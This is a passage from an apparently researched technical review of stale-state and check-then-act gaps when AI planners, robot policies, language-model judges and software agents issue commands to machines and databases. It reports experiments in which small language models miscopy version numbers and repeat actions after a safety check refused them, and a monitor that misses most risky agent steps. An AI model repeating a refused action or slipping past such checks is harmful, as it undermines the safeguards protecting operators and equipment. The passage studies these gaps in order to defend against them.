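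The scope of the version matters inside the controller too. In one test, the controller owned three rapidly changing values besides the line's mode. With a single version for everything in the controller, 37% of valid restarts failed to run when the three values changed a combined 60 times a second. At 150 changes a second 92% failed, and at 300 all of them did. With a version for the line's mode alone, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands, however fast the values changed. Both versions caught every undone pause, so the wider one added no protection for a command that depended only on the mode.

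The best arrangement tested for this conveyor is therefore to keep a version number for the line's mode inside the controller. A fast signal such as pressure needs a version number that advances only when the signal crosses its limit. This adds little work for the store if there are only a few such signals.

Computing power was less of a problem than a poorly chosen validity window. One core of an embedded board validated 148 to 168 commands a second, far more than a planner that needs a second per decision would send. But the gateway rejected valid commands when the network delay exceeded the validity window.

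### Stops

To test XAIR's rule that a stop cancels earlier restarts, the researchers delayed a restart's last check by 40 milliseconds and sent a stop up to 60 milliseconds after submitting the restart.

Without cancellation, XAIR's gateway released the restart after the stop in 238 of 330 trials, and in 245 of 330 trials with an atomic commit. This happened every time the stop arrived while the check was waiting. With cancellation, no restart followed a stop in either set of 330 trials, and the only restarts released in those trials went out before the stop did. All 100 valid restarts in each control group still went out.

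An atomic commit without cancellation doesn't help, because a restart's preconditions can still hold after a stop. For example, the planner's restart requires RUN mode and an open gripper, and stopping the conveyor doesn't necessarily change either.

This test ran on a single host with one clock, so it did not cover clock errors. It also used only one XAIR process. A plant with two would need a stop sent through one to cancel restarts waiting in the other, and D'Agati and colleagues did not test this.

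### What remains untested

All the controllers were software without physical inputs or outputs. In a factory, the signal from a pause button reaches the PLC through an input circuit, and a motor takes time to start and stop. The results include neither delay. The experiments used simulated links, home-grade Wi-Fi and a long-distance connection, whereas many plants use wired industrial networks. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that a field trial with a physical PLC is still missing.

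The main experiment was repeated five times in the distributed setup, but most of the other results come from a single series of trials. Trials within a series share the same timing and equipment, so 1,100 of them are weaker evidence than 1,100 independent trials. This matters more for the position of the interval on each network than for the zeros, which follow from the design.

All of these results come from one research group testing its own software. The work dates from October 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated it. The code and the data for every trial are public, so others can check the analysis and run the same tests on a physical controller.

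### Other gates for AI commands

Other groups have tested gates between AI planners and equipment, but most gates check whether a command is permissible or sensible, and a later pause doesn't change the result of that check. In May 2026, Or reviewed eleven lines of research and found that none of them alone covers the whole step from a model's proposal to an authorised physical action.

As D'Agati and colleagues describe it, Petel's typed-plan firewall, presented at a 2026 workshop on secure cyber-physical systems, turns a planner's output into commands of fixed types and ties each one to a version of the plant's policy. It rejects doubtful commands and records each refusal so that engineers can replay it. The policy version would expose a command approved under old rules. A pause changes the state of the line but not the rules, so detecting that change would need a separate check.

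Filters for hardware limits have a similar weakness. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes software placed between a language model and a laboratory apparatus for trapped ions. The software enforces limits such as the maximum radio-frequency power, but it doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. A fixed power limit is easier to enforce than a precondition about the apparatus's current state because it can't go out of date during the execution gap.

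*Device Context Protocol* (2026), a design for small devices that language models control, encourages a dry run before an irreversible operation such as unlocking a door. The dry run returns a predicted result without changing anything. It can reveal a wrong command, but someone may step up to the door between the dry run and the actual operation. To protect against context drift, the device would have to check again when it turns the lock.

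Judging whether a command suits a faulty plant is harder than judging whether it stays within limits. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared ways of making this judgment on a simulated acetone plant. Language-model agents responded to 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an assumed total loss of $399,000. With three of the four models tested, agents whose actions passed through a validator reduced the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000.

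With the fourth model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the number of stops depended heavily on the kind of validator. The agent had 13 stops without validation, 7 when fixed rules determined which actions were admissible, and 15 when a language model judged the actions instead. An extra check can therefore make the outcome worse, although one model in 20 scenarios is weak evidence for ranking validators in general. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated could have prevented the stop, so no validator could have helped by choosing among them.

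Another validator simulated each action's consequences before the plant carried it out. It used the same model as the simulated plant, so its predictions lacked the errors that a real plant would introduce. A real plant would also keep changing while the simulation ran. Comparing versions afterward would show whether the state the simulation started from was still current.

The closest parallel to XAIR comes from mobile networks. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a planner that detects little traffic and proposes putting a radio cell to sleep. This is safe only if the neighbouring cells have enough capacity. While the checking software gathers evidence about them, another planner may reassign the same resources. The software therefore compares versions again just before it releases the command,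 and checks that its lease, a permission with a time limit, is still valid.

A refusal protects the network but leaves the task undone. In a radio emulation, Liu and colleagues had a script resend a command immediately after a version mismatch. This raised the share of commands delivered on time from 77.3% to 89.9%, though the network had to carry some additional commands. The result supports using version checks outside factories, but it doesn't replicate the conveyor results because the equipment and the measure of success are different.

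Automatic resending would be risky for the conveyor. If the controller refused a restart because an operator had paused and resumed the line, and a script immediately resent the command with the new version number, the belt would start as it would with an ordinary interlock, and the refusal would protect nobody. Liu and colleagues' design re-evaluates a refused command only after recorded progress and limits the number of attempts. After a pause, a suitable condition for another attempt would be a new decision that accounts for the interruption, or confirmation from the operator that nobody is near the belt.

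## Experiments on robots driven by learned policies

The preconditions of a conveyor restart can be listed and compared with the state of the plant. A learned robot policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, provides no such list and constantly makes new decisions. Experiments on these robots therefore measure how well they perform a task under delay, and most remedies compensate for the delay instead of checking whether conditions have changed.

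### Why large models output chunks

The largest of these policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), have billions of parameters and compute too slowly to choose every movement separately. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters that is meant to send the robot a new command every 20 milliseconds. On a desktop graphics card, π0 needs 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it starts to generate any movement. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, takes at least 321 milliseconds on a data-centre card even when optimised for speed.

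A VLA therefore outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one computation. A typical chunk has 50 actions and lasts one second, and the robot often executes about half of it before switching to a new one. Chunks also keep the motion coherent. A policy that chose each action separately might start to pass an obstacle on the left and then swerve to the right. But with chunks, the robot can't respond to new information until the next chunk.

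### A chunk that runs late

The camera captures the scene at step t, and the model takes D control steps to compute a chunk of K actions. The model plans these actions for steps t to t + K, but the robot executes them from t + D to t + D + K. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this prediction-execution misalignment. The image also gets older as the robot executes the chunk. With steps of 20 milliseconds, a delay of 5 steps and 25 actions per chunk, the image is 0.1 seconds old at the first action and 0.58 seconds old at the last.

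In an example with invented figures, a gripper moves along a line toward a cup at 10 centimetres, and each computation takes two steps.

1. At step 0, the gripper is at 4 centimetres. The policy starts to plan seven actions: six moves of 1 centimetre, then closing the gripper.
2. During steps 0 and 1, the robot executes two moves left over from the old chunk, which take the gripper to 6 centimetres.
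3. At step 2, the new chunk is ready. If the robot executes it from the first action, the gripper ends up at 12 centimetres and closes 2 centimetres too far.
4. If the robot skips the first two actions, whose time has passed, four moves remain and the gripper closes on the cup.

Skipping works only if the old moves match the ones the new chunk assumed. If the old chunk was slowing down and moved the gripper by half a centimetre twice, the gripper is at 5 centimetres when the new chunk arrives, and it closes at 9, short of the cup. If someone pushes the cup to 15 centimetres during the computation, the gripper misses it whether or not the moves match, because the robot can predict its own movements but not the push.

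*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skipping expired actions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The VLA tested, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 96.6% of trials without a delay. With a delay of 5 steps, it succeeded in 46.9% of trials when the robot executed each chunk from the first action and 89.5% when it skipped the expired actions. With a delay of 20 steps, the rates were 2.5% and 68.3%. Skipping the expired actions without further correction, here called plain switching, is the usual baseline for the remedies below.

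### Waiting or computing while moving

The robot could instead stop after each chunk and wait for the next. Its own position then stays the same during the computation, so the new chunk starts from the right place. But the pauses slow the task, and an arm that keeps stopping moves differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

A robot that waits for each computation before moving also reacts late. In the worst case, something changes just after the camera has captured an image. The robot then finishes the current computation, executes the whole chunk of actions and computes again before it can respond. If a computation takes L and a chunk takes E, the reaction time is E + 2L. A robot that computes continuously while moving needs at most 2L. For π0.5 on a data-centre card, with half-second chunks, Tang and colleagues calculate worst-case reaction times of 546 milliseconds with waiting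 and 46 without, based on measured computing times and excluding network delays. Shorter chunks would narrow the difference, but the robot would pause more often.

In some tasks, such as throwing, catching and balancing, the robot can't pause. Black and colleagues built a test from such tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator.

Computing the next chunk of actions while the robot moves causes problems where the chunks join. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new chunk takes it under. Either path works alone, but switching partway makes the arm jerk. Averaging the two softens the jerk but can steer the arm toward the obstacle. On a real robot with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

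### Smoothing the joins

Real-time chunking (RTC), which Black and colleagues proposed in June 2025, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It works with policies that generate a chunk by refining random numbers over several rounds, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot keeps executing actions from the old one. RTC fixes these actions in advance at the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest to fit them, as some image generators fill in a missing part of a photograph.

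Fixing only those actions often left the model free to switch to a different plan right afterward. RTC therefore also pulls the later actions toward the old chunk, with a weight that decreases over time. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the delay is 4 steps and the robot executes 5 actions between the starts of two computations. The weights are then:

- 1 for the first 4 actions, which the robot will have executed before the chunk is ready.
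- c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1) for the next 7, where c falls in equal steps from 7/8 to 1/8. The weight falls from 0.71 to 0.01.
- 0 for the last 5, because the old chunk has no actions for those steps.

In each round of refinement, RTC estimates the finished chunk, multiplies its difference from the old chunk by these weights, and uses the result to adjust the new chunk. This correction raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which lengthens the delay. RTC must also estimate the delay in advance, and it uses the longest recent one. If a computation takes even longer, the robot executes old actions that RTC had left free to change, and its motion can jerk again where the chunks join.

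Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5 on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding shirts. Across all methods, the robot ran 480 trials, or 28 hours of movement. The delay was initially about 6 steps, and adding 100 or 200 milliseconds raised it to about 11 or 16. The researchers measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. RTC's throughput stayed the same at all three delays, while throughput fell steadily when the robot waited. The extra delay probably did RTC so little harm because the objects in these tasks mostly stay still until the robot moves them.

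A December 2025 version of RTC avoids the extra computation by changing how the model is trained. Agouzoul (2026) explains in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the model receives the first few correct actions during training and learns to predict only the rest. The number of given actions varies at random to imitate different delays. On SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, a chunk took 403 milliseconds with this version, 405 without any correction and 470 with the original RTC.

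Even with a smooth join, the actions the robot executes during a computation come from the old chunk and may not suit the new image. To address this, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes REMAC, a further training stage for an existing policy. REMAC leaves the first few actions of each chunk out of the training error, so the model learns only from actions it will execute. As training continues, it replaces more of the correct actions in the model's input with the original policy's output, which teaches the model to correct imperfect plans. In operation, a new chunk starts from the old chunk's leftover actions instead of random numbers. Wang and colleagues tested REMAC on 12 simulated tasks and in three real-world settings, and report higher completion rates without extra computing time.

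### Correcting for the robot's own motion

RTC makes the new chunk continue the old motion, but the model still plans from the robot's position when the computation started. VLASH, from December 2025, gives the model the position the robot will be in when the new chunk starts. It calculates this position by adding the moves the robot will make before then to the current position, as controllers with classical state prediction do. In the cup example with the slower old chunk, this gives 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 centimetres, so the policy plans five moves instead of six and reaches the cup.

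VLAs tend to rely on the image and make little use of the robot's position, so supplying a better position isn't enough. Tang and colleagues therefore train the model on the same image with positions and actions from several later moments. Since the image is the same each time, the model has to use the position to find the right actions.

In Kinetix, VLASH solved 81.7% of the tasks at a delay of 4 steps, and plain switching solved 51.2%. Tang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot in two fast games. In table tennis, VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves, while RTC, plain switching and waiting returned none. In whack-a-mole, where the robot strikes targets that light up at random, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for RTC, 8.6 for plain switching and 3.2 for waiting.

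During a computation, the robot's position changes and so does the image, because the arm looks different in it and may move an object or uncover one. FutureRTC, from July 2026, predicts both the position and the image. It leaves the VLA as it is and adds two small networks. One corrects the predicted position, because an arm never follows its commands exactly. The other predicts the features that the VLA would extract from the future image. It does this by shifting the current features according to the arm's planned motion and filling in what the arm uncovers. On π0.5, FutureRTC adds 3.6 milliseconds to a 99-millisecond computation.

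Jiang and colleagues tested which input matters more by giving the models the true future image, the true future position or both, which is possible only in a simulator. The robot executed each chunk from its first action. At a delay of 20 steps on LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 1.9% of trials with only the true position, 95.8% with only the true image and 96.6% with both. For SmolVLA, the rates were 6.6%, 16.4% and 77.6%. π0.5 therefore hardly used the position, while SmolVLA needed both inputs. Neither model had received VLASH's special training, so the result doesn't count against VLASH, but it helps explain why VLASH needs that training.

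Jiang and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot stack plates, fold a towel and hang up cups. The delay was about 170 milliseconds, and in a second round they added another 150 milliseconds. FutureRTC had a higher success rate than plain switching, RTC and VLASH on all three tasks, with 20 trials per task.

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the future image features and position, but trains the predictor together with the policy. The real-robot tests recorded both the success rate and the size of the jump between chunks, which shows whether smaller jumps lead to more successes. In one test, a small arm in Minnesota had to put a cube in the right compartment of a tray. It received its movements from a server in New York and had to request each chunk one second in advance.

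| Method | Successes in 20 trials | Average jump between chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | 13 | 0.837 |
| Training-time RTC | 11 | 0.137 |
| JEPA-Tuner | 16 | 0.223 |

Qu and colleagues found that training-time RTC had the smoothest joins in all eight conditions they tested, but the outright highest success rate in only one, by a single trial. They suggest that a policy trained to continue the old motion may fail to change course when the task requires it. With 20 trials per condition, a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence, but the pattern across the eight conditions is stronger evidence.

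### The common test of May 2026

Most of these results come from the developers of the methods. Agouzoul, in work based on a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, compared several methods in the same software, entirely in simulation. The comparison predates FutureRTC and JEPA-Tuner and leaves out REMAC. It includes A2C2, a small second network that uses the latest image to correct each action just before the robot executes it. One correction took 7 milliseconds, which fits into a 20-millisecond step.

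The table shows approximate success rates for SmolVLA on LIBERO, with 400 trials for each figure.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, trained for up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic for this model. At 20 milliseconds per step, that is 400 milliseconds, about as long as SmolVLA took to compute a chunk on Agouzoul's graphics card.

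The VLASH figures are probably too high, because in this test VLASH received the robot's true future position from recorded data, which a real robot wouldn't have. Agouzoul treats the result as an upper bound. RTC's lead without a delay may come from more frequent planning, since there was no delay to correct. According to the listed settings, RTC could start a new chunk after 10 actions, while the robot otherwise executed 50.

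The ranking was different in Kinetix. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of 8 steps, A2C2 still solved more than 90% of the tasks, while plain switching solved fewer than 40%. Training-time RTC performed well, even at delays longer than those it was trained on. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, the original RTC was hardly better than plain switching. Training VLASH for delays of up to 15 steps improved its results at long delays but lowered its success rate by almost 10 percentage points at short ones. Among the methods that used only information available to a real robot, A2C2 was the only one near the top at long delays in both simulators.

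The delay stayed constant during each of Agouzoul's trials. It varies on a real network, which could hurt a method that has to predict when the next chunk starts.

### Conflicting scores

Success rates from different papers can't be combined into a ranking. Jiang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both tested π0.5 on LIBERO, with these success rates in percent:

| Method | 5 steps, Jiang and colleagues | 5 steps, Qu and colleagues | 15 steps, Jiang and colleagues | 15 steps, Qu and colleagues |
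|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | 89.5 | 94.5 | 76.3 | 32.4 |
| RTC | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 31.1 |
| Training-time RTC | 89.4 | 94.5 | 77.9 | 34.6 |
| VLASH | 88.0 | 52.5 | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| REMAC | 90.8 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 46.5 |
| The paper's own method | 94.2 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 58.2 |

At 15 steps, plain switching succeeded more than twice as often in one paper as in the other. VLASH was slightly better than plain switching in one and clearly worse in the other. The papers differed in the number of actions per chunk (25 for Jiang and colleagues, 10 or 15 for Qu and colleagues) and in how some of the models were trained, but neither explains the difference in results. In both, the researchers' own method came first in every column shown. Anyone choosing a method for a plant would have to test it with the plant's own robot, model and delay.

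### Reacting to a change in the scene

Joining chunks smoothly and correcting for the robot's own motion don't help if someone moves the cup. RTC uses the new image when it plans the next chunk, but the robot executes old actions until that chunk is ready, and keeping the new chunk close to the old plan can weaken the robot's response. VLASH plans from the correct gripper position toward the cup's old position. FutureRTC would predict an image with the cup still in its old place, because it derives the changes from the robot's planned motion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly in scenes where other agents cause most of the changes. JEPA-Tuner probably has the same limitation, since it also predicts from the current scene and the planned actions.

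A2C2 comes closest to a real reaction because it uses a new image for every action. It works like the fast control loop that lets a robot arm tolerate a slow planner. But Agouzoul's LIBERO test hardly measures the ability to react. Tang and colleagues note that LIBERO's scenes change slowly, so it mainly tests how well a method handles the robot's own motion. Kinetix has more movement, but the objects follow the laws of physics and nobody interferes with them.

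The clearest evidence of a real robot reacting to a changing scene comes from VLASH's two games, in which a person or the game makes the changes. Plain switching takes the same time to compute as VLASH, so it gets new images just as quickly, yet it returned none of the 20 serves. Fast updates alone were therefore not enough, and correcting for the arm's own motion probably made them useful. VLASH's training may also have helped, because it pairs an old image with the actions that a demonstrator took a moment later. This could teach the model to anticipate a ball in flight, but it is less likely to help when a person reaches into the workspace without warning.

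None of these methods detects context drift and withholds the action in response. They are designed to give the robot an action at every step, and A2C2 can change an action but not withhold it. The protective stop in Black and colleagues' experiment halted the robot, but it responded to violent movement, not to an outdated plan.

FutureRTC's prediction could in principle be used to detect unexpected changes in the scene. When the new chunk starts, the robot could compare the predicted image features with the real ones. A large difference would suggest that something other than the robot had changed the scene, and the arm could hold its position until the next computation. Jiang and colleagues don't test this. The threshold would be hard to set, because the prediction is also wrong when the robot itself does something unexpected, such as dropping a cup. A learned detector also couldn't replace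 an interlock in the controller that is responsible for a condition such as a closed guard door.

### What success rates leave out

A success rate counts completed tasks and gives every failure the same weight. In Jiang and colleagues' cup-hanging task, a cup still on the table at the time limit and a shattered cup each count as one failure. A trial counts as a success even if the arm hits something before completing the task. None of the success rates and throughput figures above separates injury, breakage or other irreversible outcomes from harmless failures.

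Retries also hide such outcomes. Tang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts per trial in their tests with cubes, although they counted each failed attempt against the success rate. Retrying is harmless with a cube, but it can't undo a spill or an injury. In Black and colleagues' tests, the robot could retry until time ran out on five of the six tasks. It couldn't repeat a failed step when lighting the candle, so that task is the closest of the six to an irreversible action. RTC's final score on it was much higher than that of a robot that waited, while on many of the other tasks the waiting robot often reached a similar final score.

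The number of trials is also too small to reveal rare accidents. If a robot breaks nothing in 20 trials, the true breakage rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Even 480 trials without breakage would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%.

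## Experiments on language-model approvals and software agents

In some designs, a language model judges each action that another program proposes, and the machine carries out only the approved ones. Each approval is a single verdict that stays the same while the plant changes, whereas a learned robot policy keeps adjusting its movements to new images. An approval becomes outdated if the action becomes unacceptable before the machine performs it.

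### Approvals that expire

Shraga and colleagues measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems that adjust themselves during operation. One of them, DeltaIoT, is a network of wireless sensors that changes its radio settings to cope with interference. An adjustment is acceptable as long as at most 10% of data packets are lost. The other four systems also each have a limit on a single number.

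The researchers recorded runs of each system and selected the actions that were acceptable when the system proposed them. They then judged each action again, unchanged, using the state recorded eight control steps later. A program with fixed rules made both judgments, so every approval was correct at first and expired only because the system had changed. After eight steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals had expired, depending on the system.

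A faster judge would help some systems much more than others. The researchers also judged all proposed actions again, including the unacceptable ones. In mRUBiS, a simulated online marketplace, the verdict changed in 16.5% of cases after one step and in 32.7% after eight. In the DeltaIoT sensor network, it changed in almost half of cases after one step and waiting longer made little difference, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would do little there.

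To catch expired approvals, Shraga and colleagues built the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It estimates how many steps an approval will last:

horizon = distance to the limit / average recent change per step

At each step, the shield computes a new average by adding 0.1 times the latest change to 0.9 times the previous average. It rounds the horizon down to whole steps and allows the action only if the delay is no longer than the rounded horizon. Otherwise, the system uses its fallback. A cap prevents the horizon from growing without limit when a value has barely changed.

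Suppose packet loss is 0.04, which is 0.06 below the limit, and has recently changed by 0.01 per step. The horizon is 0.06/0.01 = 6 steps. If the approval takes eight steps to reach the network, the shield blocks the action. If packet loss had changed by 0.005 per step, the horizon would be 12 steps and the action would go ahead.

The table shows the share of approvals that expired within eight steps.

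| System | What it controls | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Radio settings of a sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairs in an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Choice of an object-detection model | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | Assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

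The shield is a heuristic because it assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. In an invented example, packet loss has been changing by 0.004 per step and then jumps from 0.01 to 0.04. The average change becomes 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0066, which gives a horizon of nine steps. If packet loss keeps rising by 0.03 per step, it exceeds the limit after three steps, but the shield would accept an approval that takes eight. The shield can also refuse an approval needlessly after a rapid improvement, because the average counts changes in either direction and so the horizon shortens.

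A shield could also reach a low expiry rate by refusing everything, so Shraga and colleagues compared the mean rewards in DeltaIoT under different rules. The reward was −960 both without a freshness check and with the shield, which removed all expired approvals. A rule that used only the distance to the limit also removed them, but it lowered the reward to −1,050. A fixed validity window, which rejects every approval older than a set age, lowered it to −1,200, probably because it rejects old approvals even when the value is far from its limit and barely moving.

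The comparison covers only one system and one delay. It also provides little evidence about safety, because the reward was as high without any check as with the shield, even though 24% of the approvals had expired. Either those expired approvals did little harm by this measure, or the shield's fallbacks lowered the reward about as much as blocking expired approvals raised it.

In a separate test, the language models Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and two small open models acted as judges. On DeltaIoT, 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions each model approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures combine approvals that expired with approvals that were wrong when the model gave them, because the test didn't compare the approvals with the state at the time of judgment. A faster judge would reduce only the expired approvals, so a designer couldn't tell from these figures which problem to fix.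 Shraga and colleagues have not yet tested the shield on approvals from a language model.

Like the worst-case bound, the shield suits a tank level but not a conveyor's mode.

### Harmful and harmless changes in a database

Agents that work entirely in software also act on old observations. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports that an average of 6.51 seconds pass between an agent's observation of a computer screen and its next action. These agents change records, messages and web pages instead of moving machinery. A database can check a condition and write the result in one operation, much as a PLC can within one scan. It can also make other programs wait until the write is finished, but a plant shouldn't make an operator wait to press pause. Plant designers can therefore use the experiments below to help decide what a check should compare, but not to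 estimate how often conditions change in a plant or how long a motor takes to respond.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied whether checks can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The study used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting an access right. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it (release it for use). Before the agent's command reaches the database, another program changes the snapshot's record, either by adding an audit note or by marking the validation as failed. Both changes advance the record's version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation makes the promotion wrong.

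The researchers forced such changes into the interval between reading and writing, and compared three checks that the database performs as part of the write:

| What the check compares | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes under declared conditions | Undeclared hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter for the whole test system | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| The version of the record | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
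| The stated conditions | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Without a check, 45.5% of writes in this test were unsafe. The share was the same when a program checked the conditions and then wrote to the database in a separate step, because every change came between the check and the write. When changes came at random times instead, at most 0.2% of the separately checked writes were unsafe. Random changes therefore rarely fall in the short gap between check and write, which agrees with the small average risks calculated for the gateway.

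Needless refusals become a serious problem on a busy system. In one test, 16 programs each made 20 changes a second, and 70% of the changes were harmless. The agents completed 77.8% of their attempts safely when the database checked the stated conditions, 33.5% when it compared the record's version, and 3.5% when it compared the system-wide counter.

The perfect score for the stated conditions partly follows from how the test defines harm. Zheng and colleagues count a change as harmless if it leaves all the stated conditions true, so even pausing and resuming the conveyor would count as harmless. The 80% and 100% figures also depend on the mix of changes in the test. The check on the record's version let through only the changes that didn't touch the record.

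### Conditions missing from the check

The five undeclared hazards in the table show what happens when the list of conditions is incomplete. They included an approval that expired after the agent read it and a newer snapshot promoted in the meantime. Checking the stated conditions stopped none of the five in 20 trials of each. The two version checks stopped three because the change advanced the version of the record. They missed the other two because the relevant change was in a different table. In one, another program had started to use the file that the agent wanted to delete, and in the other, the quota for additional workers had run out. Even the counter for the whole test system didn't cover those two tables.

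This result also applies to plants because it depends only on what a check covers. A counter that seems to cover everything still needs testing, because a designer can leave out a table or a machine without noticing.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the check for the deleted file. They added a condition that no other program may be using the file, and ran 100 trials with each kind of timing. The condition blocked every deletion when the other program had already finished registering its use. But it blocked none when the registration was still in progress as the deletion began, because the database evaluated the condition using an earlier state. Requiring both programs to acquire the same lock first made the repair work in all 100 trials with this overlapping timing, and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

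If a conveyor restart needed a similar lock on the product variant, the added delay would probably depend much more on the network between the PLC and the scheduling system than on the 0.2 milliseconds measured inside one database.

Permissions can cause the same problem when another system manages them. In a further test, one service confirmed the agent's permission, and the database then carried out the write without checking again. When someone revoked the permission between these steps, the write still went through. This happened in 9.1% of the test's decisions.

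### Version numbers written by the model

A version check works only if the expected version number is that of the state the agent read. Zheng and colleagues compared having the language model copy this number into its proposal with having the software record it when sending the state to the model.

Some models often wrote a different version number from the one they had read. For example, a model might read version 17 but write 18. If a failed validation then advances the record to 18, the numbers match and the database promotes the invalid snapshot. When the database checked the models' own numbers, 4.9% of 3,456 decisions by three models led to unsafe writes, but none did when it checked the numbers recorded by the software.

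The rate of unsafe writes depended strongly on the model. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number reliably, and their rates of unsafe writes were at most 1.1%. All of these models are small enough to run locally, and larger ones may copy numbers more accurately. But there is little reason to rely on a model for this, because software can easily record the number without error. In the conveyor design from D'Agati and colleagues' experiments, the gateway already reads the version itself.

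### What a model does after a refusal

A planner that can try again may repeat a refused command. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on cases where a harmful change had led to a refusal, so any repetition of the action would have been unsafe. They varied what they told the models.

| Information given to the model | Share that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with the state from a replica | 48.2% |
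| The version has changed, with the authoritative state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the authoritative state | 5.2% |
| Which precondition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The models differed widely. Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 96.5% of cases when it received only the version message and the replica's state, but in 4.6% when it received the specific reason.

Explaining the refusal therefore prevents most of the dangerous repetitions, at least in these models. The check is still needed, and it would still let through a repeated command with the new version number, as with automatic resending. In the conveyor example, a message such as "refused because an operator paused the line at 14:02" would give the planner a reason to wait for confirmation, while "version mismatch" would mostly prompt it to try again. The 1.6% that still tried again are a reason to let the controller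 or a person decide when to allow another attempt.

### Agents that call several tools

A software agent often checks something with one tool and acts with another, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) collected 66 such tasks in a test set called TOCTOU-Bench, covering banking, travel, messaging and office work. They examined the correct sequence of steps for each task and judged that a change between two steps could invalidate the result in 56 of the tasks.

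They tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- Monitoring the agent for risky pairs of steps, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the descriptions of the tools. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
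- Fusing a risky pair into a single tool, so that the agent doesn't stop to think between checking and acting. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

All three together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs in 66 tasks, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 55 of the 66 plans counted as vulnerable but only 12% of the runs did. A run counts as vulnerable if a change could have caused an error, so the figures measure how exposed the agent was, not how often it acted on outdated data.

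Fusing the tools is the most promising defence for a plant, because it removes the model's computing time from the interval between check and action. A gap of 0.07 seconds remains. A PLC that scans every 10 milliseconds would complete seven scans in that time, and an operator's pause could take effect in any of them. The monitor's poor results suggest that tool descriptions alone don't reveal which steps depend on each other, so an engineer who knows the plant would probably have to identify the risky pairs.

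### Agents that use web pages

Web pages change without the agent doing anything, which makes them more like a plant than a private database is. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. (They are a different group from the developers of FutureRTC.) The tests covered three kinds of change: elements moving or appearing, values such as prices being updated, and codes expiring.

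All ten agents failed when values changed or codes expired. Three withstood layout changes because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code, while the others clicked at a position on the screen. These three still found a button if it moved, and if it disappeared, the action usually failed instead of hitting something else.

In a factory, a command can likewise identify a part by its serial number or by its coordinates. If the part is gone, a command that uses the serial number can fail safely, provided that the gripper can read the number, while one that uses coordinates may pick the wrong part. Neither helps if the right part is in place but has failed an inspection since the decision, just as the button's identity didn't help when the price changed.

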